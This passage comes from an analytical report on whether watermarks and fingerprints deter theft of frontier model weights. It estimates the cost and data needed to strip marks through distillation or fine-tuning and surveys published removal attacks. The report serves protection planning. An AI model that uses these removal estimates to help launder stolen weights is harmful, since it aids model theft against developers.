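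Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces training compute several times, which would lower the cost of the new training run from $0.4 billion to roughly $0.1 billion. In experiments on image models, Lukas and colleagues found that the quickest way of copying a watermarked model into a new one took about 40% of the normal training time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet. For GPT-4.5, those percentages would be $100 million to $160 million. The similarity to Epoch AI's figure may be a coincidence, since the image models were far smaller than GPT-4.5.

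The follower would have spent another $2.2 billion on experiments, data and staff to build the model on its own. With the stolen model as a teacher, it can skip much of this work, because it knows the design and can use the model to generate training data. If it still needed 10% to 50% of that spending, which is a guess, copying would cost $0.3 billion to $1.2 billion in total, or 12% to 46% of the saving, and the follower would keep at least $1.4 billion.

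A watermark that doesn't survive copying therefore can't make removal cost the full saving, even if the owner makes every other form of removal impossible, because the thief would copy the model instead. Removal could cost the full saving only if the stolen model didn't help the thief build a clean one.

The dollar figures leave out the time and quality lost in copying. A new training run takes about two months or more, which could use up half of the four to eight months the follower gained. The copy will probably also be somewhat weaker than the original. A thief in a hurry may care more about these losses than about the price of the chips.

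### Watermarks that survive copying

The best evidence that a watermark can survive removal attempts comes from small image models. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* calls copying a model into a completely new network the strongest removal attack, and cites one earlier design that resists it. But the owner had to train 72 models to create that mark and needed a larger dataset than usual. If each final training run cost as much as GPT-4.5's, 72 would cost $29 billion. A developer would have to use far smaller models, then show that the resulting mark also survives copying between large ones. The paper's own certified mark is much cheaper to add but doesn't resist this kind of copying.

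Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarking schemes and found little resistance to removal. On ImageNet, two watermarks survived the quickest form of copying, but other forms removed each of them. The attackers needed at least 500,000 images for ImageNet, whose training set has 1.2 million, but the stolen model labelled them. A thief who copies a language model has an easier task, since unlabelled text is free on the web.

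For language models, the hope is that a student also learns the teacher's patterns of word choice. Christ and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which models trained on watermarked text produced watermarked text themselves. They add that the inherited mark is much harder to detect, that nobody has proved that it can't be removed, and that further training destroyed it in one of the studies.

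*OpenStamp* reports better detection. On two collections of text, its test recognised 89% to 99.8% of the passages written by student models, with false alarms on 1% of unmarked text. These rates are weak evidence about theft, because in this method an owner trains the student in order to pass the mark on. A thief would try to prevent that, for example by also training the student on other sources.

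### Measured removal costs

Before 2025, most removal tests used image classifiers, and attackers needed less and less data. Liu and colleagues used 20% of the training data to cut the share of test inputs that triggered the watermark from almost 100% to below 20%. Accuracy fell by 0.3% on handwritten digits and 1.7% on CIFAR-10. In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) removed ten widely used watermarks with less than 2% of the training data and kept at least 90% of the models' usefulness. They needed no data for five of the ten.

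These results have little bearing on large language models, which more recent work has tested directly. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested marks against changes that people routinely make to open models without meaning to remove a mark: storing the weights with less precision, deleting some of them, merging two models, and further training. Most marks survived some of these changes, but none survived all of them. That includes the mark by Christ and colleagues, whose added biases are easy to remove.

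Attacks on fingerprints, which are marks that let an owner recognise a stolen model, have also been cheap. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed fingerprints from several language models with fewer than 1,000 training examples and report that the models performed as well as before. They also transferred the removal from one model to others without repeating the training, so removing the fingerprint from a second stolen model could cost even less. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely defeated ten recent schemes while keeping the models highly useful.

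| Work | Models | What removal needed | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Small image models | 20% of the training data | 0.3% to 1.7% of accuracy |
| Lukas and colleagues | Image models | Almost no time for some marks, a large share of training time for others | Up to 3 percentage points of accuracy |
| Lu and colleagues | Image models | Under 2% of the training data, or none | At most 10% |
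| Zhang and colleagues | Language models | Fewer than 1,000 examples | Little or none, according to the paper |

Newer marks may be harder to remove. *OpenStamp*, from August 2026, claims that its mark resists further training better than earlier ones. Its detector recognises at least 99% of marked text while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked text. The paper describes weak resistance to later changes as a key limitation of existing methods, and it tests its mark on only two models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

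The *OpenStamp* method also works only while the developer keeps the original, unmarked version of the model's last layer secret. A developer that adds the mark after training probably still has unmarked copies, and a thief who steals one of those spends nothing on removal. A developer that relies on such a mark should delete the unmarked copies or guard them more closely than the marked ones.

There appears to be no published removal test at frontier scale. Christ and colleagues used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier running-cost example is about 300 times the size of the larger one. Size may help the owner because, as Lederer and colleagues point out, larger networks have more room to hide a mark. A frontier model may also be harder to change without damage, since a thief doesn't have the tasks and graders its developer used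 in reinforcement learning.

An estimator can still work out the cost of removal by assuming that the results for small models carry over to larger ones. If 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each were enough to remove the watermark from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, one pass over them would take less than one chip-hour of arithmetic, though the thief would need many chips at once to hold the model. Staff would account for nearly all the cost. Five engineers working for three months at $80,000 each per month would cost $1.2 million, or 0.05% of the follower's saving.

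If the thief instead had to train once on 2% of the original data, the computing would cost about $8 million, or 2% of the cost of the final run. Training on 20% of the data would cost $80 million, which is 3% of the saving. Present evidence therefore suggests that removing the watermark from GPT-4.5 would cost roughly $1 million to $100 million, although a test on a real frontier model could easily change that range.

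Removing the watermark could also make the model less useful, and that could hurt the thief more than any of this. Suppose removal lowered the model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by 3 points (an invented figure). The frontier advances by about 14 points a year, so the thief would lose about two and a half months of progress. A follower that stole the model to gain four months would lose more than half of that gain. A small drop in average test accuracy can hide such a loss if it falls on the ability the thief wanted.

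Removal costs also fall over time. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* describes how researchers in 2019 and 2020 broke several marks that their designers had presented as resistant in 2017 and 2018. A thief can keep a stolen copy and wait for a better attack, because the owner can't strengthen the mark in it. But the copy loses value during the wait. Leading models often lose their lead within about seven weeks, so a mark that holds for a year or two may be good enough for the owner.

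The owner can shorten that period by proving a theft. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* notes that anyone who sees the secret key in a dispute can then train the mark away. An owner could put several keys in the model and reveal one at a time, but each additional key may make the model less accurate. The paper also outlines a proof that doesn't reveal the key, which would suit a developer that expects more than one thief.

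### A thief who never shows the model

An intelligence service that runs a stolen model in a sealed building, or a company that uses one only to write its own software, has no reason to remove the watermark because the owner will never get to test the model. These thieves spend nothing on removal, and even a perfect watermark wouldn't reduce their saving. Lederer and colleagues class watermarks as a reactive protection for this reason. A developer that fears such thieves has to prevent the theft or make the weights unusable without permission.

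The standard is meant for thieves who sell access to the model or publish it. Lederer and colleagues assume the thief redistributes the model, for instance through a paid online service, and Lu and colleagues describe a thief who hosts a competing service. A capable follower fits this description well, because it can't earn much from the stolen model without letting customers use it. The owner can be one of those customers, and if the follower publishes the weights instead, the owner can inspect them directly.

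Even a seller can leave the mark in and accept the risk. What the mark costs the thief is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

> Cost of the mark to the thief = the lower of (removal cost) and (expected loss if the mark stays)

If the follower expects a 10% chance of a judgment like the $407 million against Hytera, leaving the watermark in has an expected cost of about $41 million, so it won't pay $400 million to remove it. Even if the watermark made the judgment certain, the $407 million loss would be only 16% of the follower's saving. So even a watermark that nobody could remove wouldn't make stealing GPT-4.5 pointless for that follower unless it led to much larger penalties or the loss of customers and chips.
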